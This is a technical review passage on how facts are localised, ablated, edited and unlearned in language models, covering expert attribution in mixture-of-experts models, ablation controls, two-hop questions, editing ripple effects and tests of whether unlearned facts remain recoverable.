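Many recent large models, known as mixture-of-experts models, replace each MLP with a set of smaller blocks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to a few of them. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied two of these models, GLM-4.5-Air with 106 billion weights and Qwen3-30B-A3B with 30 billion. Both choose eight of 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer.

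Their attribution method relies on the fact that a model often answers a question correctly in some languages but not in others. They asked each question in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset, and looked for experts that the router used more when the answer was correct. Several steps excluded experts with other roles:

1. They left out the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the language itself.
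2. They excluded experts that were among the most heavily used for more than 5% of a dataset's questions.
3. They subtracted each expert's average use in each language.
4. They kept an expert only if its use differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers, and by more than a minimum amount.

The method selected an average of 20.4 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 16.7 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a maximum of 25. The researchers then gave those experts the router's lowest score, so that the router chose others in their place, and asked the question again in every language. They repeated the test with the experts found for a different question, and then with the same number of randomly chosen experts.

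| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The comparison with another question's experts is more informative than the one with random experts. Switching off random experts could do little damage because most experts have little to do with factual questions. Another question's experts passed the same selection steps, so the small effect of switching them off suggests that the method rarely picks experts that all factual questions need. If the researchers swapped experts within each dataset, as the separate results for each dataset suggest, the dataset made up entirely of prehistory questions also provides a rough control for topic. GLM-4.5-Air lost 47.5% of its correct answers with a question's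 own experts switched off, compared with 8.0% with another question's.

GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions in any language. There is no matching count for ablating the other question's experts or random ones, and a question the model had originally answered correctly in only one language could easily be among the 69 by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain most of them, however, because the model had answered the average question correctly in about ten languages. If each answer had an independent 48% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten would be below one in 1,000. The losses probably cluster, with some facts failing in almost every language and others in hardly any.

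The researchers used the same questions in the same languages to choose the experts and to test them. Testing them in languages held out from the selection would show whether they matter for the fact in general. The method works only for facts that a model answers correctly in some languages but not others, and it was markedly less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages.

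Experts hold about 95% of GLM-4.5-Air's weights, so 20 of them, though a small share of the model, contain roughly 350 million weights, three times as many as GPT-2 small. That is far more than one fact should need. Bandarkar and colleagues say their method does not establish whether the experts store a fact or support some step in retrieving it. They also made the router favour the selected experts, but this did not improve answers, so they found no evidence that the experts are sufficient.

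### When a random control is not enough

A set of neurons can pass the usual tests without carrying any information about the fact. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small single-author preprint, gives an example. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a capital from two cities, labelled A and B. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other.

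For each of ten questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in two layers. Six had the largest measured effect when zeroed alone, and the other six were chosen using a gradient-based estimate. Yavuz then set their activations at the last token of the prompt to different values.

| Replacement | Median change in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Zero, in 12 random neurons from the same layers | 0% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
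| Values from a capital question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a capital question with the other correct letter | +1% |

The first two rows show that the model depends on these neurons, but not that it uses them to know capitals. Ablating them also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. The other rows show that the model answers just as well with values from a question about a different country. The activations hardly vary between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, which contains no information about Paris or about which letter is correct.

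The selection method probably contributed to this outcome. Zeroing a neuron removes its whole activation, including any part that is the same for every question, so choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing favours those with large constant activations. Integrated gradients starting from zero have the same bias.

Ten questions in one small model are too few to show how often this happens, and zeroing the neurons never reversed an answer. But even one counterexample shows that a random control cannot establish that neurons carry a particular fact. In a second study by Yavuz, on two-step questions, the selected neurons did respond to values from other questions.

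### Zero, average or another question's value

Zero, mean and resampling ablation can give different results because they remove different things. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on "What is the capital of France?" and adds that amount to the logit of "Paris". The table shows how far the logit falls under four replacements, depending on when else the neuron is active. Its activation is 0 wherever it is not active.

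| The neuron is active on | Zero | Average over ordinary text | Value from "capital of Germany" | Value from "currency of France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all text | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| questions about any capital | 2.5 | about 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| any question about France | 2.5 | about 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| only questions about France's capital | 2.5 | about 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Zero ablation gives the same result for all four neurons. Replacing their activations with averages over ordinary text distinguishes only the neuron that is always active. Distinguishing the other three requires replacement values from two questions, one about the same relation for a different country and one about a different relation for the same country.

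The result of mean ablation depends on which texts go into the average. If the average comes from capital questions instead of ordinary text, ablating a neuron that responds to every capital question would show no effect, just like ablating one that is always active. Yavuz's replacement values all came from capital questions, so the neurons could be of either kind.

Balogh's recurring neurons look closer to the always-active kind, since at least three of the eight are active on 79–88% of all tokens in Wikipedia text. The knowledge neurons in BERT, by contrast, had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that express the fact and close to 0 on random text. This does not show whether a neuron for Ireland's capital is also active for France's. Activation values from a question about another capital would test that.

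Resampling a neuron's value from the question about Germany may raise the logit of "Berlin" as well as remove support for "Paris", so the margin between the two logits mixes both effects. Resampling can also miss essential neurons. The model has to recognise that a question is about a capital, and resampling from another capital question cannot reveal the neurons that do this, because both questions need them.

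The right replacement value depends on the purpose. Zeroing shows whether the model relies on a component's output at all, while a value from a closely matched question shows whether that output depends on the particular fact. As Yavuz notes, Zhang and Nanda showed in 2024 that conclusions from activation patching also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and which metric they use. The only way to find out whether the choice matters is to try more than one.

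In the mixture-of-experts models, the router sent tokens meant for a removed expert to the next-best one, so another expert's output took the place of the missing one, rather than zero or an average. This keeps the layer's output fairly normal, but the new expert may supply some of what the old one did, so a correct answer after the removal does not show that the original expert was unimportant.

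### What each control rules out

As a control, the experimenter can remove other components, ask the model other questions, or set the same components to a different value. Removing components chosen for another fact is a stricter test than removing random ones, because they passed the same selection process. The test is even stricter if the other fact shares its subject or relation with the original fact.

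The mask that Bayazit and colleagues trained without control facts showed that control questions in the same format are just as important. But control questions alone would miss damage that appears only in other uses of the model.

None of these controls separates a store from a gate, which takes an attempt to recover the fact after the removal.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Alternative explanation it removes |
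|---|---|---|
| Random components | Removes equally many components of the same type from the same layers | Removing that many components would harm the answer whichever ones they were |
| Matched facts | Removes the components found for another fact of the same kind | The method finds components that all such facts need |
| Matched format | Asks about other facts in the same format after the removal | The removal has damaged the model's handling of that type of question |
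| Replacement value | Uses an average, or the component's value on a closely matched question, as well as zero | The model is reacting to an abnormal input or missing a constant signal, and has lost no information about the fact |
| General ability | Tests ordinary text and unrelated tasks after the removal | The removal has damaged the model broadly |

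## Questions that use the fact as an intermediate step

In nearly all the experiments so far, the fact supplied the answer, so a model could answer correctly by reciting it. A two-hop question instead requires the model to use one fact to reach an answer found in another. One of Yavuz's examples is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer, Scar, follows from two facts, (The Lion King, main character, Simba) and (Simba, father's killer, Scar). Simba links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers call such a link the bridge entity.

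A model that composes the two facts works out "Simba" internally and then looks up who killed Simba's father. But it may also have a shortcut. Many texts about the film name Scar as the killer, so the model may go straight from "The Lion King" and "killed the father" to "Scar". The intact model gives the same answer either way. To tell the routes apart, an experimenter could remove the fact about the main character and ask three questions:

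| Question after the removal | If the model composes | If the model uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the main character of The Lion King? | wrong | wrong |
| Who killed Simba's father? | Scar | Scar |
| Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King? | wrong | Scar |

The question about Simba's father is a control. If the model gets it wrong, the removal has done more damage than intended. A model could also have both routes, in which case "Scar" might remain the answer with a lower logit, as "Paris" did in the toy model with two stores.

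The wrong answer a model gives also helps show which step failed. A model that has lost the fact about the main character can't identify him as Simba, so a model that answers "Simba" has more likely identified him and then failed at the next step.

### From Scar to Simba

Yavuz describes a demonstration that the interpretability company Goodfire published in 2026. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. When the researchers removed 18 neurons that they had labelled the "Lion King" group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability was 0.91.

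The random control shows that the group matters, but the answer "Simba" suggests that the model could still identify the bridge from the riddle. "Simba" is also the most prominent name in the film, so a model that no longer processed the question correctly might give it as a default answer. Yavuz says Goodfire's account does not explain how the researchers chose the group's size or removed the neurons.

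Yavuz looked for the same shift in three smaller models, using 20 two-hop questions. The models got nearly all the individual facts right but only 11 or 12 of the 20 composed questions. For each model, Yavuz kept the questions where it got both facts and the composed answer right and where the answer's logit was at least 1 higher than the bridge's.

For each one, Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons at the last token of a question such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and patched them into the composed question. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons whose replacement most reduced the margin, which here is the answer's logit minus the bridge's. A drop of more than 100% means that the bridge's logit is now higher than the answer's.

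| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with the bridge, 12 chosen neurons | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answer flips to the bridge, 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Median drop in the margin | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| The same, with values from a different composed question | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| The same neurons patched in other composed questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |
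| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The neurons chosen for the Lion King question have little effect on a question about the Eiffel Tower, so they are fairly specific and are not used for two-step questions in general.

It is less clear that the model passes through "Simba" on its way to "Scar". The copied activations come from a run in which the model was about to say "Simba", and they may just carry over that tendency. The models were also already prone to answering with the bridge when they failed a composed question, typically giving answers such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Values from an unrelated composed question lowered the margin by roughly half as much as the matching values did. Yavuz accepts that part of the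 effect is disruption that does not require a matching bridge.

A second set of neurons, chosen by the effect of zeroing them, gives a test probably closer to Goodfire's. Zeroing these neurons made Qwen3-1.7B start its response with the bridge on six of the 11 questions, including the one about The Lion King. Across the three models, zeroing lowered the answer's logit more than patching did (by a median of 5.4 compared with 3.7) but raised the bridge's logit less (2.7 compared with 4.1).

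The disjoint subsets could mean that the models hold several copies of the same step, or they could arise because the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, any five of them flip the answer, and the group contains two such sets with no neuron in common. If it starts at 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

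All the interventions acted on the last token of the prompt. If the model identifies Simba earlier, while processing the name of the film, the interventions did not affect that step.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, came closer to manipulating the bridge itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a task from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues. In this example, the bridge is Texas and the answer is Austin.

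They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, computed with the model's nonlinear operations replaced by linear approximations. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons scored highly. They picked out 23 of these and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to. They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4.

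When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group of neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. If the model had relied mainly on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, it should still have answered "Austin", so the result fits composition better than a shortcut. However, the result comes from one question. The researchers chose the neurons by hand and chose a multiplier for each group, and they do not report steering random neurons for comparison. A large negative multiplier could also override a shortcut that the model would otherwise have used.

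A single neuron in the "say a capital" group had a more general effect. Arora and colleagues could scale its activation to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. As with Scar and Simba, disrupting the last step made the model give the intermediate answer.

Experiments with larger groups of neurons are harder to interpret. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "value neurons", which raise the probability of the answer, from "query neurons", which activate value neurons in later layers. Ablating the top 100 query neurons in layers 16 and 18 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, lowered performance on two-hop questions by 46.2% and 61.9% respectively. The number of active value neurons in the next few layers fell from 77 to 17. This supports the idea that some neurons matter because they activate others. But without results from ablating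 random neurons, or from asking about each fact separately after the same ablation, it does not show that the query neurons represent the intermediate fact.

The paper also reports that removing 27 neurons cut accuracy to 3.2%, while removing 27 others left it at 59.4%. Its introduction presents the 3.2% as evidence about multi-hop reasoning, but the prompt was "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", which needs only one fact. The first 27 neurons directly promoted the correct word, while the others had high importance scores but did not directly promote it. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that the answer depended heavily on neurons that promote it, but it provides no evidence about intermediate steps.

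### Why the same fact may be needed in two places

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order. If the model must first work out that a two-step question is about Tokyo, it can then use only the knowledge about Tokyo that is available in later layers. A direct question does not impose this constraint.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested OLMo-7B on two-step questions that require an invented fact. In one dataset, they fine-tuned the model on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then tested it on "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". Answering requires the new fact for the first step, and the model has already learned that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. In the other dataset, they trained it on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and tested it on the mayor of the city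 that contains Senso-ji Temple, which requires the new fact for the second step.

Each dataset had 20 names paired with 20 cities. The score is the average rank of the correct answer among the candidates, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives about 9.5. The researchers kept some layers at their original weights during fine-tuning or reset them to those weights afterwards.

| Layers with their original weights | New fact in first step: asked directly | New fact in first step: two-hop question | New fact in second step: asked directly | New fact in second step: two-hop question |
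|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

With its last eight layers reset, the model could still name the mayor of Tokyo almost perfectly, but it did poorly when it first had to identify Tokyo from the temple. A test of direct recall alone would have suggested that those layers did not matter for the fact. Fine-tuning had written the fact into both early and late layers, and only the late copy came after the point where the model identified the city.

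This is direct evidence that part of a model can be necessary for using a fact without being necessary for stating it. However, it concerns whole blocks of layers, not sparse subnetworks. The facts were new and few, and the results depended on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The model could learn the facts at either of two rates, but training at the higher one led to much worse answers to questions that needed them. Feng and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in three other models.

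*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (ICLR 2026) also finds two routes to a fact learned in fine-tuning, by moving selected weights from the fine-tuned model into the original one. The model can add information about the relation while it processes the entity's name, or it can recall the information just before answering. Sometimes it needs both routes, and sometimes either is enough.

### Teaching a model the step or the shortcut

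Whether a model composes facts or takes a shortcut may depend on how it learned the answer. Feng and colleagues tested this with invented facts and an invented link between them. They paired each city with an animal, such as Tokyo with a tiger, and made up the verbs "dax" and "wug" so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained a model first on the "dax" statements for 80 names and then on the matching "wug" statements.

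The model could learn the "wug" statements by memorising an animal for each name or by learning which animal goes with each city. To find out which it did, the researchers took the change in weights from the "wug" training and added it to a second model, which had learned different cities for the same names. If John Doe now goes with Paris, the second model should output the animal for Paris if the added weights link animals to cities, but should still output "tiger" if they link animals to names. As a control, the researchers used the weight change from a model trained only on "wug" statements. The scores are average ranks again, so lower is better.

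| Weight change added to the second model | Animal of the new city | Animal of the original city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| "Wug" training after "dax" training | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| "Wug" training only | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The model trained only on the "wug" statements learned shortcuts. The one that had already learned the cities mostly learned the step from city to animal, but it also did some memorising. In the three other models the researchers tested, the added weights carried over more of the original answers, which suggests more memorising.

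The experiment also separates a fact from the means of using it. The added weights let the second model draw conclusions from pairings of names and cities that the first model had never learned. Removing such weights would stop a model from using a whole class of facts but leave the facts in place.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) similarly distinguishes "active" facts, which support inferences beyond their own recall, from "inert" ones, which the model can recall but which do not support such inferences in a given task. The paper measured how easily a linear function could read a set of facts from the model before fine-tuning, and this predicted the inferences better than recall did. However, it tested inferences from statistical regularities, not two-hop questions with one right answer.

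### Edits that do not reach dependent answers

Knowledge editing tests the same dependence by changing a fact instead of removing it. Suppose an edit makes Harry Potter the main character of The Lion King. If asked who killed the main character's father, the model should then answer Voldemort, although nobody trained it on that answer. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, a term from Cohen and colleagues' 2024 evaluation of editing methods. MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, also tests for them.

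Yang and colleagues compared five editing methods on MQuAKE questions that the unedited models answered correctly. The table gives percentage accuracy on direct questions about the edited fact and on multi-hop questions that depend on it. MEMIT and PMET are in the same family as ROME, and Yang and colleagues developed ACE.

| Method | GPT-J: direct | GPT-J: multi-hop | Qwen3-8B: direct | Qwen3-8B: multi-hop |
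|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.4 | 3.5 | 97.1 | 2.2 |
| ROME | 64.2 | 35.0 | 51.8 | 28.8 |
| MEMIT | 62.8 | 38.6 | 53.6 | 18.7 |
| PMET | 81.6 | 37.0 | 75.6 | 20.8 |
| ACE | 99.8 | 46.5 | 99.4 | 58.2 |

After fine-tuning, the models stated nearly every new fact but rarely used one to answer a multi-hop question. Failed edits explain almost none of this gap, because accuracy was only 4.2% even on questions with a single edited fact. For the other methods, failed edits explain part of the gap, because each multi-hop question depends on one to four edited facts and all the edits have to work. If ROME succeeds on 64.2% of facts in GPT-J and the successes are independent, all four edits would succeed only 17% of the time. Its accuracy on questions with four edits was 5.1%. With one edit, its accuracy was 44.5%, still about 20 points lower than on direct questions.

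ACE changes both the layers that contain query neurons and those that contain value neurons. When the researchers skipped the three most important query layers in GPT-J, multi-hop accuracy fell from 46.5% to 38.8%. This fits Feng and colleagues' advice to edit a fact throughout the model. But ACE's advantage in GPT-J came from questions with several edits. On questions with one edit, MEMIT reached 64.3% and ACE 45.3%.

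Yang and colleagues obtained these figures using worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts, which encourage a model to write out intermediate steps. A model that writes down the edited fact can read it back from its own text, so the figures do not measure purely internal composition. Without the worked examples, ACE still scored 42.1% in GPT-J and 53.2% in Qwen3-8B.

### Whether failed edits rule out a shared store

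If one store supplied a fact for every question, changing its contents should also change every answer that depends on the fact. The failure of so many edits to do this counts against a single store, but a model with a single store could fail in the same way for several reasons:

- The edit may have tied the new answer to the wording of the direct question and never reached the store.
- The original two-hop answer may have come from a shortcut. Changing the film's main character does nothing to a direct link between The Lion King and Scar. Selecting questions that the unedited model answered correctly does not help, because a shortcut also gives the right answer.
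- The model may be unable to compose the new pair of facts. Yavuz's models failed 40–45% of the composed questions without any editing.
- The store may come too early in the model for questions that need the fact as a second step. The fact would then be present but out of reach.

Better controls could rule out some of these explanations. An experimenter could check that the model can take the remaining step by asking the same kind of question about another subject with the new bridge, such as a Harry Potter film. Using new names for people or films would prevent shortcuts, because the model has never seen text that links those names to the final answer.

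Feng and colleagues used invented facts of this kind, and ordinary fine-tuning on them also improved answers to questions that depend on those facts, unlike in Yang and colleagues' comparison. The two results are not directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues tested whether the model ranked the right answer highly among 20 candidates, which is much easier than producing it. But the invented facts also didn't replace anything the model had already learned, so some of the failure in editing experiments may come from old answers and shortcuts that the edit left behind.

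The masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained for two-step questions do not settle the matter either, for the same reason as their other masks.

A successful edit would not prove that the model stores the fact in only one place. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, models could use the new facts to answer questions that depended on them because fine-tuning had written those facts into several layers.

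## Tests of whether a suppressed fact is still stored

A wrong answer after a removal does not show whether the model has lost the stored fact or only its access to it. The main ways to find out are to retrain the damaged model on other facts, put the fact in the prompt, let the model reason, or answer many times, and read the fact from its hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream). Each test can mislead in a different way, so they are most useful together.

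### Retraining on other facts

Retraining can repair a blocked path to a fact. But retraining on the missing fact itself doesn't show whether the fact was still stored, because a model that had lost it could learn it again from the training text. In the toy model, training on "The capital of France is Paris" would bring the answer back whichever component was missing.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, show that a model can recover quickly when the training data contain what it lost. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to label names in text, such as those of people and places. They then zeroed the half of its neurons that responded most selectively to place names. The model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed names and false alarms on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training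 data, it rose to 0.915.

Neurons in earlier layers had taken over much of the removed neurons' work, including some that originally responded to words with related meanings. But the training data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned the task afresh. The experiment therefore shows that other neurons can take over a concept, but it doesn't show that the concept survived the removal. The selection of neurons is also doubtful in one of the other models, DistilGPT2, where zeroing the place-name neurons lowered F1 less (from 0.434 to 0.385) than zeroing a random half did (from 0.443 to 0.219).

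Some researchers have measured how quickly a suppressed fact returns during retraining, assuming that a fact still stored returns sooner than a lost one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that there is no reliable baseline for how long a model should take to relearn a fact it has lost. They instead retrain the model on different facts.

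They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the answer, θ the weights of a model trained on it, and *U*(θ) the weights after the removal, the information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after the removal would not differ in any predictable way. This is stricter than the definition of storage used here, because weights can contain information that no known procedure can extract.

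Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If unlearning only blocked access to the facts, retraining on some should restore access to the others. The facts have to be independent. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain.

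The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B:

- gradient difference, which makes the unwanted facts less probable while training the model to keep other text probable;
- RMU, which disturbs the activations in some layers on prompts about the unwanted facts;
- training on wrong answers.

The facts came from a list of dated events, a broad exam benchmark, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. A fourth set contained invented birthdays, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain text but did the retraining and testing with multiple-choice questions, using 628 for retraining and 157 for the test. Their measure is

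$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the facts left out of the retraining. For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. These figures come from settings in which unlearning cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on facts it was meant to keep. Stronger unlearning with RMU did not solve the problem. On the dated events, the model still recovered much of what it had unlearned even when the unlearning had reduced its accuracy on other material to 25%.

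A model that has lost the facts can still guess, so its recovery rate will be above zero. With four options and an original accuracy of 80%, guessing gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. For the birthdays, the rate was below 35% after either gradient difference or training on wrong answers. That is close to what complete removal would produce, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. After RMU, retraining recovered most of the original accuracy on the birthdays.

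Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, success in removing recently taught facts is weak evidence that facts from the original training can be removed. The birthday result was also sensitive to a small flaw in the data. Retraining recovered the information in an early version of the dataset, where a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, but not in the corrected version.

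The test can detect a stored fact only if the same mechanism suppresses both the retraining facts and the test facts. In the toy model, retraining on France's currency brings back the capital only because both facts share a gate. If each fact had its own gate, training on the currency would leave the capital's gate broken, and the capital would seem to have been erased even though it was still stored. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this possibility. It is a particular concern for the masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained, since each mask targets a single fact in a single format.

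Deeb and Roger checked how selective a barrier the test could get past by building one themselves. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on those to be kept, even though the weights holding them had not changed. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. Retraining can therefore get past a barrier that separates one group of people from another. But the barrier still covered many birthdays, so the experiment does not show that retraining would work on a barrier around a single fact.

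Bayazit and colleagues' fine-tuning after masking was not a clean version of this test, because some of the training questions may have depended on the target facts. A clean version would be hard to run on their WordNet sets, because each set has few facts to retrain on and those facts might not be independent.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

If the prompt contains "The capital of France is Paris", a model can name the capital by reading the prompt, without recalling the fact. A model that still gets the question wrong has a problem with answering questions rather than with the fact. This test takes little compute, needs no training, and can detect general damage that attempts to recover the fact might miss.

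Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, compared the two situations after editing the weights of OLMo-2-7B. The edit was meant to stop the model from reciting memorised passages, not to remove chosen facts. It relied on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises as its weights move in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high in directions that many texts rely on. Each memorised passage depends on a different direction that matters for few other texts, so the average curvature in those directions is low.

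For each weight matrix *W*, the researchers collected the activations going in and the gradients coming back. They then found the principal directions of each, with strengths μ for the activations and λ for the gradients, and rewrote the matrix in terms of these directions:

$$C = U_G^{\top}\, W\, U_A$$

The columns of *U* with subscript *A* are the activation directions, and those with subscript *G* are the gradient directions. Each entry of *C* connects one activation direction to one gradient direction, and the product of their strengths, λμ, estimates its curvature. The researchers kept the entries with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

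The model recited 99.9% of a test set of memorised passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% after it. The table shows its scores on other tasks, in percent.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Factual relations such as capitals, from memory | 74.9 | 64.4 | 86% |
| TriviaQA, with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
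| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions with a passage | 86.3 | 85.4 | 99% |
| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.1 | 73.1 | 97% |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |

TriviaQA gives the best comparison because the model was tested on it both from memory and with the page. The edit lowered its score by 13.2 points from memory but only 4.0 with the page. The model's ability to understand and answer trivia questions was therefore mostly intact, and the larger loss came from something it uses only for recall.

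The edit did not necessarily remove the facts themselves. Removing the gate in the toy model would give the same pattern, since attention can copy "Paris" from the prompt without the gate. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memorised material, and they expect it to resurface after further training. The arithmetic score also shows that the edit was not specific to recall. In one example, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

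The damage varied widely across facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, who are seldom mentioned alongside their companies in text, fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA also fell little, whereas Bayazit and colleagues saw a large drop under head tuning. The two results are compatible because their mask targeted the facts behind the questions and this edit did not.

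If the model fails to answer even when the prompt states the fact, the test needs a control, because a mask trained to suppress an answer may have stopped the model from producing the word "Paris" at all. Putting other facts in the prompt provides that control. If the model can read from the prompt that Berlin is the capital of Germany but not that Paris is the capital of France, the mask has blocked one answer and left the general ability to read answers from the prompt intact.

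### Letting the model reason or answer many times

A model that gives a wrong answer straight away may still give the right one after writing out some reasoning, or on its twentieth attempt. Neither test needs retraining, and a right answer can show that the weights contain information missing from the first answer.

Reasoning restored much of the accuracy that Elhelo and colleagues' masks had removed, but the best measurements of reasoning's effect on recall come from intact models. Calderon and colleagues separated facts that a model encodes from facts that it can recall. They asked about each fact in two wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first concert and which band played its first concert at that club. They counted a fact as known if the model was right more than half the time on all four questions. With reasoning, models trained to reason met this standard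 for 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know without reasoning, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that they did not seem to encode.

The successes in the lower range may come from guesses, inference, or stored facts that the encoding test missed. Even if reasoning recovered 15% of the facts that a mask had suppressed in a removal experiment, those facts might well be gone. A recovery rate of 50% would be much harder to explain if the facts were gone, although masked models could behave differently from intact ones.

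In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with questions that need only one fact. They tested three models with reasoning on and off, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one answer was right, and the gain often grew with the number of answers. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, reasoning nearly doubled that chance in some comparisons. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

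Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole effect. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined when the filler ran past about 2,000 tokens.

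The rest seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the others to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the gain in the chance of at least one right answer, and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model first gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but gave the right one after seeing a list of the earlier kings.

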